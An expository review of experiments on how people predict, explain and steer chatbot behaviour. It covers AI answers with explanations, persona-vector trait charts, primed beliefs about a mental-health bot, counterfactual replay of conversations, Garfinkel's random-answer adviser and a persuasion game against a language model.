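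In the first experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Both increases were statistically significant. About half the explanations were written by a language model and the rest were heatmaps of the image, and the figures combine the two.

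In the other experiments, separate groups of 20 students got different kinds of help with ten problems. Cohen and colleagues chose the problems so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The second experiment used the visual puzzles again, and the third used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

| Task and what students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
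|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students with probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as students with explanations, but the difference across the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of help, though it was significantly higher with each of them than when students worked alone (24.6%). The explanations also came from a different AI system (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) than the probabilities (a small network trained on such puzzles), and the two groups saw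 different selections of problems.

On the LSAT questions, students with a language model's explanation were significantly more accurate than every other group and corrected the most errors. Cohen and colleagues report that the groups differed significantly in correcting errors, but they give the same test statistic, to two decimal places, as for accuracy. One of the two may be a copying mistake, so the accuracy result is safer.

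Students who saw the AI's explanations were 24 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. About 16 of these points came from accepting right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones. Even with explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Each question had four options, so a student who ignored the AI and guessed would correct 25% of its errors, and one who knew the AI was wrong and guessed among the other three options would correct 33%. Students who saw probabilities corrected 35%, only slightly more. ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so its probabilities were a poor warning of errors.

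The two tasks also used different kinds of explanation, which may matter. For the puzzles, Claude explained only why its chosen answer was best. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 commented on every option, so a student could compare its case for the wrong answer with what it had written about the right one. The expert explanations also covered every option but helped less, so that coverage can't be the whole reason. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the AI and the style of explanation together, so the effects of each can't be separated in their results.

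Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system that explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or explained nothing. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. It was slightly lower when the advice was wrong, but still at least 5.59 in every group, so explaining the system's uncertainty did not make people noticeably more doubtful when they had reason to be.

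## Predicting a chatbot that one has set up oneself

People who write a chatbot's instructions know part of its hidden rule before they start. On companion platforms such as Character.AI, users describe the personality they want, and the model receives this description as a *system prompt* before every conversation. *Neural Transparency* tested whether people can predict what their own instructions will do.

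Eighty adults in the United States wrote at least 100 characters of instructions for a companion chatbot that would support someone through difficult times. They then forecast its scores on eight traits, each on a scale from 0 to 10 between two opposites, such as honest and sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Next, 42 participants saw a chart of their bot's predicted personality, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the instructions, but doing so restarted the conversation.

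### From activations to a chart

The researchers scored the forecasts against the numbers behind the chart, not against what the bot went on to say. These numbers come from the model's *activations*, the values that its layers compute while it processes text. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, a small one whose activations anyone can record. The researchers went through these steps for each trait:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5, another language model, wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, for instance to answer with compassion or with detachment. It also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
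2. Llama answered every question under every instruction, which gave 400 replies, and the researchers recorded its activations.
3. GPT-4.1 mini rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers dropped replies that did not match their instruction.
4. They averaged the activations for each side of the trait and subtracted one average from the other. The result, b, is a direction in the space of activations, called a *persona vector*.
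5. They took the activations, a, at the end of a participant's instructions and measured how far these extend in the direction of b.
6. They divided this score by the most extreme one they had obtained from instructions designed to show the trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible.

The fifth step uses the formula

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

If the model had only two activations, b = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1) would give s = (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. If the most extreme instructions had scored 4, the chart would show the trait at 50%. The chart is a ring of wedges, one for each pole, and a longer wedge means a stronger trait.

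To check the scores, the researchers had Claude write 25 more instructions per trait, at five levels of strength. These levels accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. So the scores tracked the intended strength least closely for some of the traits that matter most for safety. The researchers did not compare the scores with how participants' bots behaved in the chats.

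### Where the forecasts went wrong

Each person made 16 forecasts, one for each pole of eight traits. The researchers could analyse only 15, because nobody's instructions registered as toxic. On average, people misjudged 11 of these. The table gives the average error divided by the standard deviation of the errors, so a value of 1 means a large and fairly consistent error.

| Trait | Expected too much | Expected too little | No reliable error |
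|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathetic (0.74) | | Unempathetic |
| Encouragement | Encouraging (1.19) | | Discouraging |
| Hallucination | Truthful (0.98) | | Hallucinatory |
| Sycophancy | Honest (1.06) | Sycophantic (0.42) | |
| Humour | Funny (1.04) | Serious (1.82) | |
| Formality | Casual (1.06) | Formal (0.35) | |
| Sociality | Antisocial (0.23) | | Social |
| Toxicity | | Respectful (0.29) | |

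The paper gives 0.17 for "respectful", the same figure as for "discouraging", but its test statistic implies 0.29.

The researchers see an optimism bias in these errors. People did overestimate four desirable traits, but the small errors for "respectful" and "antisocial" go the other way. The count of 11 also overstates the number of separate mistakes, because someone who expects a funnier bot than she gets will usually expect a less serious one too, which the table lists as two errors.

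People's apparent success at judging four of the traits is weak evidence of insight. Hardly anyone would ask for an unempathetic or discouraging companion, so a forecast near zero is easy to get right. Large errors in opposite directions can also average out to near zero.

The scale may explain some of the overestimates. A participant who marks 9 out of 10 for empathy is forecasting a score of 0.8, four-fifths of what instructions designed for maximum empathy could achieve, but she had no way of knowing that her answer would be compared with those instructions. The researchers suspect that converting a coarse scale made the forecasts look more extreme than people intended.

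The forecasts look better when judged by correlation, which doesn't depend on where the scale ends. For all 15 traits, people who forecast more of a trait tended to have written instructions that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People could therefore tell fairly well which instructions would make a bot more empathetic, though not by how much. This takes little knowledge of the particular model, since someone who asks for empathy can predict it just by assuming that chatbots follow instructions.

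### What the chart changed

Participants forecast the traits only once, before anyone saw the chart. The study therefore can't show whether the chart made their predictions more accurate. It can show whether people felt better able to predict unintended behaviour after the chat, and those who had seen the chart did not. The other comparisons were these:

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
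| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages in the chat | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Reached the personality they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the bot after the chat (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it is doubtful evidence that the chart raised trust, because the group with the chart was slightly, though not significantly, more trusting at the start. The change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the two groups. Many participants never revised their instructions, and the final bots in the two groups had similar personalities.

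People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05, but there is no measured benefit to go with these ratings. If anything, the trust result is a little worrying. People had expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the chart showed on average, so one might expect seeing it to make them more cautious. One participant had explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the bot gave it little weight, and then got false information from it.

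*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a follow-up with 246 people that did measure accuracy after the chart was shown. This time the researchers wrote the instructions, one set for a helpful assistant and one for a bold role-playing character. Participants read them, forecast six of the bot's traits, chatted for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. In a second session with the other bot, some participants saw no chart, some a fixed chart based on the instructions, and some a chart that changed after every message.

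In the first session, which had no charts, the typical error before the chat was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the character, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ten minutes of conversation did not reduce the errors, which were 0.64 and 0.69 afterwards, measured against the bot's average scores during the chat. Someone who marked the middle of every scale would have smaller errors than these if all the true scores lay within 0.6 of the middle, so people may have marked points near the ends too often.

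In the second session, people with a chart were modestly more accurate than people without one, and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one. People without a chart grew more confident that they could predict the bot, by 0.41 points out of 7, while those with a chart did not.

This benefit was measured, but the chart displays the same scores that count as the right answers. Karny and colleagues argue that people could not simply copy the scores, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. Still, someone who has watched a wedge stay short for ten minutes already knows most of the answer. The result shows that people can read the chart and remember it, but not whether they can predict the bot's replies any better.

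One participant ignored the chart, found the bot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The bot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the rating counts as a very large error. Yet the replies did read as supportive, and someone trying to predict what the bot will say next might do better with this participant's impression than with the score. Another participant's impression agreed with the score. The bot's empathy score dropped when the conversation turned to personal finance, and the participant, who had only the fixed chart, found the bot robotic and uncaring.

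### One chatbot, three descriptions

People can also form expectations of a bot from someone's description of it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 310 people one of three descriptions of a chatbot for mental health support. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, one group heard that it was a text-completion program without motives, another that it had empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. About half of the participants then talked with a bot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Within each half, everyone used the same bot, whatever description they had heard.

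According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the bot was caring came to see it as described, as did 79% of those told it was neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for the manipulative description.

The paper's supplement supports the lower figure. GPT-3 users who saw the bot as manipulative rated it on a dozen questions, and their average on each is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests a group of 16 people. Similar arithmetic suggests that 52 GPT-3 users had heard the manipulative description, so even if all 16 were among them, the share would be only 31%. The corresponding maximum for ELIZA is 36%, so the 44% figure can be right only if it counts something else. The 88% figure is also very unlikely to include ELIZA users, since only about 15 of the 150 ELIZA users saw the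 bot as caring.

The descriptions still had a clear effect on how GPT-3 users rated the bot from 1 to 7:

| Description people heard | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Effective at mental health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 |
| No motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 |

ELIZA's average ratings on these questions were about 2 or lower in every group. The description made no reliable difference to them, which suggests that a description can't make up for a bot that plainly doesn't work.

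### How the conversations drifted

Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think a bot is caring treat it more positively, which makes its replies more positive, and that suspicion has the opposite effect. The team looked for this loop by using two standard programs to score the tone of every message.

The supplement shows the loop clearly only in the negative direction. When GPT-3 users saw the bot as manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. When they saw it as caring, its replies became slightly more positive, though the trend was reliable with only one of the two programs, and their own messages did not become more positive. Conversations with ELIZA showed almost no reliable trend, as one would expect from a bot that follows simple rules.

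Even the negative drift is weaker evidence than it looks, because these figures group people by the motive they reported after the chat, not by the description they had heard. Some may have started out neutral, had a bad conversation and then decided that the bot was manipulative. The analysis also seems to treat about 400 messages from the same 16 people as independent, which would make the trend look more certain than it is. The fall over a typical conversation was small, at most about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment shows that a description changes how people judge a bot. It doesn't establish the loop, though the loop remains plausible because a language model's replies depend on what people write.

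### When a wrong belief predicts well

Even a plausible loop is a problem for tests of understanding, because a person's expectation can help produce the behaviour she expects. Suppose a bot mirrors its user's tone, replying warmly to 90% of friendly messages and curtly to 80% of unfriendly ones. Ana has heard that the bot is caring, so she writes friendly messages and always predicts a warm reply. Ben has heard that it is manipulative, so he writes unfriendly messages and always predicts a curt one.

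| Who predicts | Replies to that person's own messages | Replies to fixed messages, half of them friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who expects warmth | 90% correct | 55% correct |
| Ben, who expects curtness | 80% correct | 45% correct |
| Someone who knows the bot mirrors tone | 80% to 90% correct | 85% correct |

Ana and Ben hold opposite beliefs about the same bot, but if tested on their own conversations, both would score as well as someone who knows the rule. More conversation won't correct their beliefs, because neither sends the kind of message that would show the mistake. The problem is worse for someone who has set up the bot, because her expectations shape its instructions as well as her messages.

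### Separating a correct prediction from a self-made one

The table's remedy is for the experimenter to choose the messages. He should send them to a fresh copy of the bot, or to one that has been talking with someone else, so that Ana's earlier messages can't affect the replies.

Karny and colleagues already have suitable material. To check their scores, they ran simulated conversations using prewritten messages in shuffled order, each meant to bring out one pole of a trait. Messages meant to bring out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those meant to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. An experimenter could show participants such messages after a chat and ask which ones would change the bot's behaviour most. Nothing the participants had written could affect the answers. Ideally, the experimenter would score their predictions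 against independent ratings of the bot's replies as well as its activations.

If the person wrote the bot's instructions, the experimenter also needs to know how much anyone could predict from reading them. He can give the same instructions to a second person who has never talked with the bot and ask for the same predictions. If the two do equally well, chatting with the bot did not measurably improve the first person's predictions. This comparison would also show whether the people who set up bots in *Neural Transparency* knew anything about them that a stranger could not have learned from the instructions.

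Another option is to combine fixed messages with different descriptions of the same bot. If people told that the bot is caring predict more warm replies than people told that it is manipulative, at least one group must be wrong, because both are predicting the same replies. This only works if the bot is identical for both groups. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 people discussed a personal decision with a partner they believed was either an AI or another participant. Both partners were language models, but the supposed human had instructions to play a person, so any difference between the two sets of conversations could come from those instructions as well as from people's beliefs.

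Fixed messages, however, may be ones the person would never send. If Ana is always polite, knowing how her bot reacts to insults is of little use to her, and her 90% accurately measures how well she can predict her own chats. Experimenters should therefore report both scores. The 35-point drop on the fixed messages shows how much Ana's success depends on her continuing to write as she does.

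## Finding the message that caused a reaction

Ana's second task was to say which of her messages caused a curt reply. To score her answer, an experimenter has to know the cause.

If he wrote the hidden rule, he can usually read the cause off it, but even a known rule can make several messages responsible. Clegg's attitude depends on his previous attitude, which depended on the participant's previous reply. Substituting his rule into itself, and leaving out the random steps and the ends of the scale, gives

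Clegg's new attitude = 2 × latest reply − 2 × previous reply + his attitude two turns ago

Changing the previous reply by one step would therefore have moved Clegg as far as changing the latest reply by one step, but in the opposite direction. A participant who blames only the latest reply has missed an equally strong cause.

### Measuring a message's effect

Nobody can read causes off a language model in this way, so the experimenter has to measure them by counterfactual replay. He defines the effect of a message as

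effect = rate of curt replies in the full conversation − rate with that message replaced

Suppose Ana's eighth message gets a curt reply. The experimenter copies the conversation up to that reply, has the bot answer 100 times, and gets 80 curt replies. When he replaces message 3 with something neutral and repeats the process, he gets 30. When he replaces message 5 instead, he gets 75. Message 3 therefore raised the rate of curt replies by 50 percentage points, and message 5 raised it by 5.

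With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. Message 3 clearly mattered, but message 5 may have had no effect. To reduce the margin for message 5 to 5 points, the experimenter would need about 530 runs of each version.

An effect of 50 points makes it likely, but not certain, that message 3 caused the particular reply Ana received. We can imagine pairing each of the 100 full runs with a run that had the same random draws but lacked message 3. Eighty of the full runs are curt, and 30 of their partners are. Between 10 and 30 of the 80 curt runs must have a curt partner, because at most 20 of the 30 curt partners can belong to the 20 warm runs. Message 3 made the difference in the other 50 to 70, so the chance that Ana's curt reply depended on it is between 63% and 88%. More replays of this kind won't narrow that range much.

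The result also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the message. Suppose message 3 was "Wrong again, useless thing." If he replaces it with "Thanks", he measures the effect of an insulting complaint compared with gratitude. If he replaces it with "That's still not right, sorry", he keeps the complaint and measures the effect of the insult. Ana might say that the bot turned curt because she complained, or because she was rude, and testing each explanation takes a different replacement. Deleting the message is riskier, because it also shortens the conversation. If a bot turns curt after ten messages, deleting any one of them would delay the change, so every message would look like a cause.

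He also has to decide what to do with the bot's replies between message 3 and message 8. If he keeps them, the conversation may include the bot's apology for a mistake that nobody has mentioned. He will also miss any effect that message 3 had through those replies, for instance by making the fourth one curt, which set the tone for the rest. If he has the bot write them again, he captures that effect, but Ana's later messages may no longer fit the conversation. Either choice is acceptable, but they measure different things, so he should choose one before he scores anybody.

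### When either of two messages is enough

Replacing one message at a time can miss the cause completely. Suppose a bot turns curt after any insult, and Ana insulted it in messages 2 and 6. In another set of invented figures, the experimenter gets these results:

| Version of the conversation | Curt replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 90 |
| Message 2 replaced | 90 |
| Message 6 replaced | 90 |
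| Both replaced | 10 |

Changing only one of the messages has no effect, because the other is enough to make the bot curt. Changing both has an effect of 80 points. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*. If the experimenter tested the messages only one at a time, he would conclude that nothing Ana wrote had mattered and mark her wrong for blaming an insult.

The separate effects can also add up to more than the real total. If the bot turns curt only when an insult follows a complaint, replacing either message removes the whole effect. Each message then gets credit for all 80 points, so their separate effects add up to 160, twice the real total.

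One way to divide the credit is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. The experimenter starts with both messages replaced and puts them back one at a time. Whichever insult returns first raises the count from 10 to 90, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each insult 40 points. The same method gives 40 points each to the insult and the complaint in the opposite case, so the experimenter still has to say whether either message was enough or both were necessary.

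Testing combinations of messages soon requires a lot of replies. A conversation with eight messages has 28 pairs and 256 possible combinations of kept and replaced messages, and running each combination 100 times would take 25,600 replies. The experimenter might instead test each message on its own, and then only those pairs whose messages look alike or that Ana names together. If either insult was enough to cause the reaction, he should accept either one as correct.

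The experimenter also needs a chance level for comparison. If one of eight messages caused the reaction, a random guess will be right one time in eight. But someone who always blames the latest message, or the rudest, may do much better without having learned anything about the bot. As with bots that people set up themselves, a fairer comparison is with someone who has only read the transcript.

### Replays of real messages

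Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, applied a version of this method to messages from real people. The messages came from a study in which 111 people worked on an endgame puzzle in Othello, a disc-capturing board game, with help from a chat assistant based on GPT-5.5. The assistant always had the best next move and a picture of the board, so its replies differed mainly in the kind of help they gave. Some named the move, while others described the position or gave a hint.

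In the records, the odds of the assistant naming the best move were about 13 times higher when a player asked outright what to do. But players may ask outright at particular points in a game, or after particular exchanges, so the records alone can't show that the wording caused the difference. Li and colleagues therefore had another language model change one feature of players' messages, then gave the assistant both versions with the same earlier conversation and the same board.

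One kind of rewrite turned a suggestion into an open request, such as changing "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" Across 149 messages, the share of replies naming the best move rose from 46% to 94%. Another kind turned a question about the next move into one about the previous move. Across 32 messages, the share of replies describing the board rose from 16% to 94%.

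Changing an open request to a suggestion had a smaller effect. Across 132 messages, the share of replies naming the best move fell 20 points, from 94% to 74%, compared with a 48-point rise for the reverse change. Suggestions therefore got the best move 46% of the time in one set of conversations and 74% in the other. Either the rest of the conversation also mattered, or the suggestions the language model wrote differed from those the players wrote.

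The same rewrites changed the replies of three other assistants in the same direction, but by different amounts:

| Assistant | Board described, after asking about the previous move instead of the next | Best move named, after making an open request instead of a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
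| Gemma 4 31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

Someone who had learned from one of these assistants that open requests bring direct answers would be right about the others too, but could badly misjudge the size of the increase, which ranged from 18 to 55 points. Li and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how often each assistant usually names the move. An assistant that already does so in most replies has little room to do it more often, and one that rarely does has little tendency to build on.

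These results are good evidence that wording affects the assistant's next reply, but weaker evidence about any single message, because the analysis compares only one reply to each version. Across all four assistants, a description of the board appeared only in the reply to the rewritten message in 86 of 131 pairs, and only in the reply to the original in one. That difference is far too large to be chance, but in any one of the 86 pairs, the original message might have produced a description on a second try. To find out what caused the curt reply in Ana's conversation, an experimenter would have to replay the conversation many times. The experimenter would also have to test changes to earlier messages, whereas the Othello replays changed only the message just before the reply.

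The evidence for the large effect of asking about the previous move has two other weaknesses. First, the question changed from "What would you recommend now?" to "How did b7 turn out?", which also names a square and no longer asks for advice, so the shift to the past may not be the only cause of the change in replies. Second, language models judged which replies described the board. On a sample of 50 replies, their agreement with a human coder was only 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which replies named the best move was 0.81, so the results on open requests are more reliable.

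Li and colleagues had first tried using language models to simulate the participants in 270 whole conversations. The simulated players reproduced some patterns but reversed another. The assistant was less likely to name the best move when real players reasoned aloud in a message, but more likely to name it when simulated players did, so the researchers went back to real messages. An experimenter who wants to know what caused Ana's curt reply should likewise start from what Ana wrote instead of simulating her.

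The replays measured what effect the messages had, but nobody asked the players whether they knew. The players' messages, the rewrites and the assistant's replies would be good material for testing whether players can explain the assistant's reactions. An experimenter could show a player two versions of a message and ask which one made the assistant name the move.

### People looking for the cause of a failure

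Experiments that do ask people for causes have used agents in games. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee, or making it inefficiently. The robot operates in a small grid world with a kitchen. Its recipes could require strange ingredients, such as lava or milk straight from a cow, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee.

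The researchers knew the cause of each failure because they had created it. They trained the robot in one fixed layout until it depended on that layout, then moved, blocked or removed a single object. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

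Everyone saw the video and four stills from it. Thirty-seven of the participants also saw, next to each still, a picture of what the robot had expected. The robot already had a *world model*, which predicts what the world will look like after an action. To make these pictures, Singh and colleagues trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order. Given the action the robot should have taken and its result, this model draws the scene that would have come before that action. If someone has moved the stove, for example, the picture might show it in its old place.

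| What the researchers had changed | Correct with the extra pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needs | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the recipe needs | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needs | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe does not need | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Without the extra pictures, people found the cause just over a quarter of the time. This was much better than guessing, but someone who always picked the right object and guessed what had happened to it would have done about as well (25%). With the pictures, people were right more than twice as often and took no longer, at about three and a half minutes per scenario in both groups.

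In the last kind of failure, the most interesting for Ana, the robot had learned its kitchen so rigidly that it failed when an object it didn't need was missing. Only one of the 33 people without the extra pictures found the cause, though guessing would have produced about two correct answers. They had probably looked for something that mattered to the recipe, as one would with a human cook. Even with the pictures, only ten of 37 people found it. People looking for the cause of a chatbot's reaction may similarly overlook a detail of wording that would hardly affect a person.

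The extra pictures also made the task easier by showing the expected scene beside the real one, so participants could look for the difference. This would be hard to copy in a chat. The equivalent would be to show Ana her transcript with one message changed and the reply the bot would then have given, which more or less tells her the answer. To find out whether such help teaches people anything, an experimenter would have to show them altered transcripts for some reactions and then ask about others.

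In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experts to find causes in a more complicated game. Each had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years. They watched a trained agent play MicroRTS, in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight, and wrote down what seemed to affect what. They then compared their lists with a graph that a program had worked out from the same play. The graph might show, for instance, that having more barracks leads to more light units.

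Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the lists matched the graph, but they do report how well the experts predicted what would happen next. The experts answered all eight questions correctly when they could see a graph for the current position, and four of eight when they could see only earlier positions and a list of which features mattered. This is encouraging, but eight answers in each condition are very few, and the researchers present the results as exploratory.

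A matching score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the graph is itself an estimate. The program calculates it from recorded games, on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both a cause and its effect. The graph also depends on how certain a link must be to be included. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required certainty from 90% to 95%, an example graph lost five links, and raising it to 99% removed three more.

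Two of those last three links joined the agent's heavy units and its ranged units, each reducing the other. The same loop appeared in the graph for a single position, where it puzzled one expert until the experimenter explained it. The expert then accepted it as a clear and valid trade-off in what the agent builds. This may well be right, since resources spent on one unit can't go to another. But the expert accepted the explanation because it made sense, and had no way to check it against what the agent would have done otherwise.

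Neither study shows how well people would do in a conversation. The causes were objects and units on a screen, the participants only watched, and in the coffee task they chose from a short list. Ana would have only eight messages to choose from, but each has a topic, a length and a tone, and any of these might have caused the reaction. She also wrote the messages herself. This could help her, since she knows what she was trying to do at each point, but it could also mislead her, since she may assume the bot responded to what she meant.

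### Reasons for random answers

People can also find reasons where there are none. In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (2019) describes an experiment in which students put about ten yes-or-no questions on a personal problem to an adviser. The adviser was an experimenter whose answers had been chosen at random in advance, so the students' questions could not affect them.

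One student was failing physics and wondered about switching to mathematics. The adviser told him not to switch, and said he could improve his study habits and get a physics degree. A few questions later, the adviser said the student could not develop good enough habits, would not get the degree and should leave university. The student didn't object to the contradiction. He concluded that it would be foolish to keep working towards a degree, and added that he had felt all along that an inventor didn't really need one.

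According to Garfinkel, none of the students had trouble finishing the session or summarizing the advice. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, didn't know enough about their situation, or had answered a slightly different question. Sometimes they reinterpreted their own question to fit the answer. They also credited the adviser with their own ideas. When the physics student asked whether he should come to the university every evening to study and heard "no", he thought the adviser was telling him not to study there.

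Some students suspected a trick but still didn't work out the truth. They found it hard to see an answer as something that just happened to come after their question. Even when they took it as evidence of deceit, they were still treating it as a response to them. They tended to drop the suspicion when an answer made good sense or agreed with what they already thought. When they learned what had happened, all of them were surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

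Every question had an effect of zero, because a replay with any of them replaced by a question about the weather would have produced the same answers. Garfinkel doesn't report how many students did each of these things, so the experiment can't show how common they are. The students also had good reason to look for sense in the answers, since they believed a person was advising them, and nobody asked them which words had produced a "no". Still, the experiment shows that a conversation can seem coherent to someone whose messages have no influence on it. Garfinkel later worked with ELIZA, the rule-following program from the 1960s, and thought that it too depended on users to make sense of its replies.

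A more recent experiment used magic tricks instead of random answers. Twenty-one students tried a phone app that appeared to use AI to detect their lies with uncanny accuracy and to control choices they thought were free. In fact, a person was secretly producing the effects. The students had no ready way to work this out, but they still explained in various ways how the AI did it, though some of their accounts left the question open. The researchers suggest that when an AI is hard to explain, people may talk less about what it thinks or wants and more about how it functions. Garfinkel's students instead explained odd answers by what the adviser knew or intended. Either kind of explanation can fit everything a person has seen and still be wrong about the cause.

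An explanation test for Ana should therefore include some curt replies that none of her messages caused. The experimenter could toss a coin before certain turns and, on heads, secretly instruct the bot to be curt for one reply. He would then ask Ana which of her messages caused each of several curt replies, allowing "none" as an answer.

The experimenter would have to score the two kinds of reply separately. Suppose Ana's messages caused ten curt replies and the coin caused another ten. If she finds the right message for all of the first ten but also blames a message for each of the others, she scores 10 out of 20, the same as someone who says "nothing I wrote" every time. If the experimenter had asked only about the first ten, Ana would have had a perfect score, and he wouldn't have discovered that she can't tell when the bot is reacting to her.

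## Steering a partner toward a goal

Ana's third task was to get a warm reply within five messages. Clegg's players had a similar task, but they could only pick attitudes from a list, and some succeeded without being able to say how. The players in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* wrote their own messages. They had to get a bot to choose one of three policy proposals, and could do so only by telling it some facts and withholding others.

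### One round of the persuasion game

In one scenario, the three proposals concern the regulation of language models. Each may raise, lower or leave unchanged safety, the speed of development and public trust. The researchers set the bot's value for each of these to +1 if it "likes" an increase, −1 if it "dislikes" one and 0 if it is indifferent. The bot adds up the effects it knows about, weighted by these values, and picks the proposal with the highest total. The player knows all nine effects, including four that the bot doesn't.

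The table shows a round with figures invented to fit the study's example. All three things have positive value for the bot, and the player has to get it to choose A.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Bot's total at the start | Total with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (bot doesn't know) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (bot doesn't know) | +1 (bot doesn't know) | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (bot doesn't know) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

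The bot starts out preferring C. The player tells it that A would speed up development, which raises A's total to 1. This ties A with C, and in a tie the bot stays with the proposal it preferred first. The player then tells it that C would reduce safety, so C drops to 0 and the bot switches to A. If the player also mentions both of B's advantages, B reaches 2 and the bot switches to B. The researchers designed every round so that the player fails by telling the bot either nothing or everything.

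In half of the games, the player can see the bot's values and what it already knows. In the other half, the player has to ask for this information. The bot answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and an argument that contains no new fact has no effect on it.

Asking a bot what it values matters because the values vary at random. If the bot in the example had disliked fast development, the player's first message would have pushed it further from A. Players also cannot assume that a bot wants what people usually want. One bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The person playing against it asked what it liked, then pointed out that C would increase competitiveness while A would reduce it, and the bot switched to A.

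### How often people and a model succeeded

With three proposals to choose from, one might expect a chance level of one in three. It is much lower, because the bot starts with one wrong choice and ends with another if it learns everything. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. A player who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

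(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both needed facts then come up. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. The researchers used a rounder figure of 10% in the first experiment and 7.5% in the later ones.

A player could do better without understanding the bot. She could reveal facts one at a time, ask the bot after each one which proposal it prefers, and stop when it prefers hers. On the same assumptions, this works whenever both needed facts come up before either harmful one, which happens one time in six. So 17% is a fairer benchmark for someone who steers by trial and error.

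The first experiment compared 124 people with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In two later experiments, people replaced the bot. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the player's proposal.

| Target | Target's values and knowledge | People | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Bot | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
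| People with assigned values | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 54% | 94% |

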